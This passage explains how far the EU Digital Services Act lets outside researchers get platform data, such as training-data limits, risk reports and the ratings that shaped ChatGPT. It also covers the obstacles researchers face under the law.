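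Most of the data that could identify forgetting is not public. Most of the largest services have their EU base in Ireland, and by mid-2026 the Irish regulator had not ordered any of them to release such data, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*. An applicant must show that the research would help people understand systemic risks in the EU. The company can then ask for changes to the request, and the dispute may go to mediation. Annabell (2026) writes in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the law never defines "data" and that companies take it to mean only predefined sets of aggregated and anonymized figures. A company could argue that the age limit on its training data, or a prediction for a format it no longer shows, does not count as data.

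Companies must also publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of these documents, which makes it easier to compare companies and years. The reports might help date a major change in a ranking system, but they are too infrequent to track a cycle that lasts weeks.

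Outsiders can collect a chat assistant's answers, but not the ratings that shaped each version. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that it did so because ChatGPT now includes search and the law has no category for large AI services. It is unclear whether this designation lets researchers request the ratings that shaped ChatGPT's tone. Even if it does, they would also need the same records from a rival.
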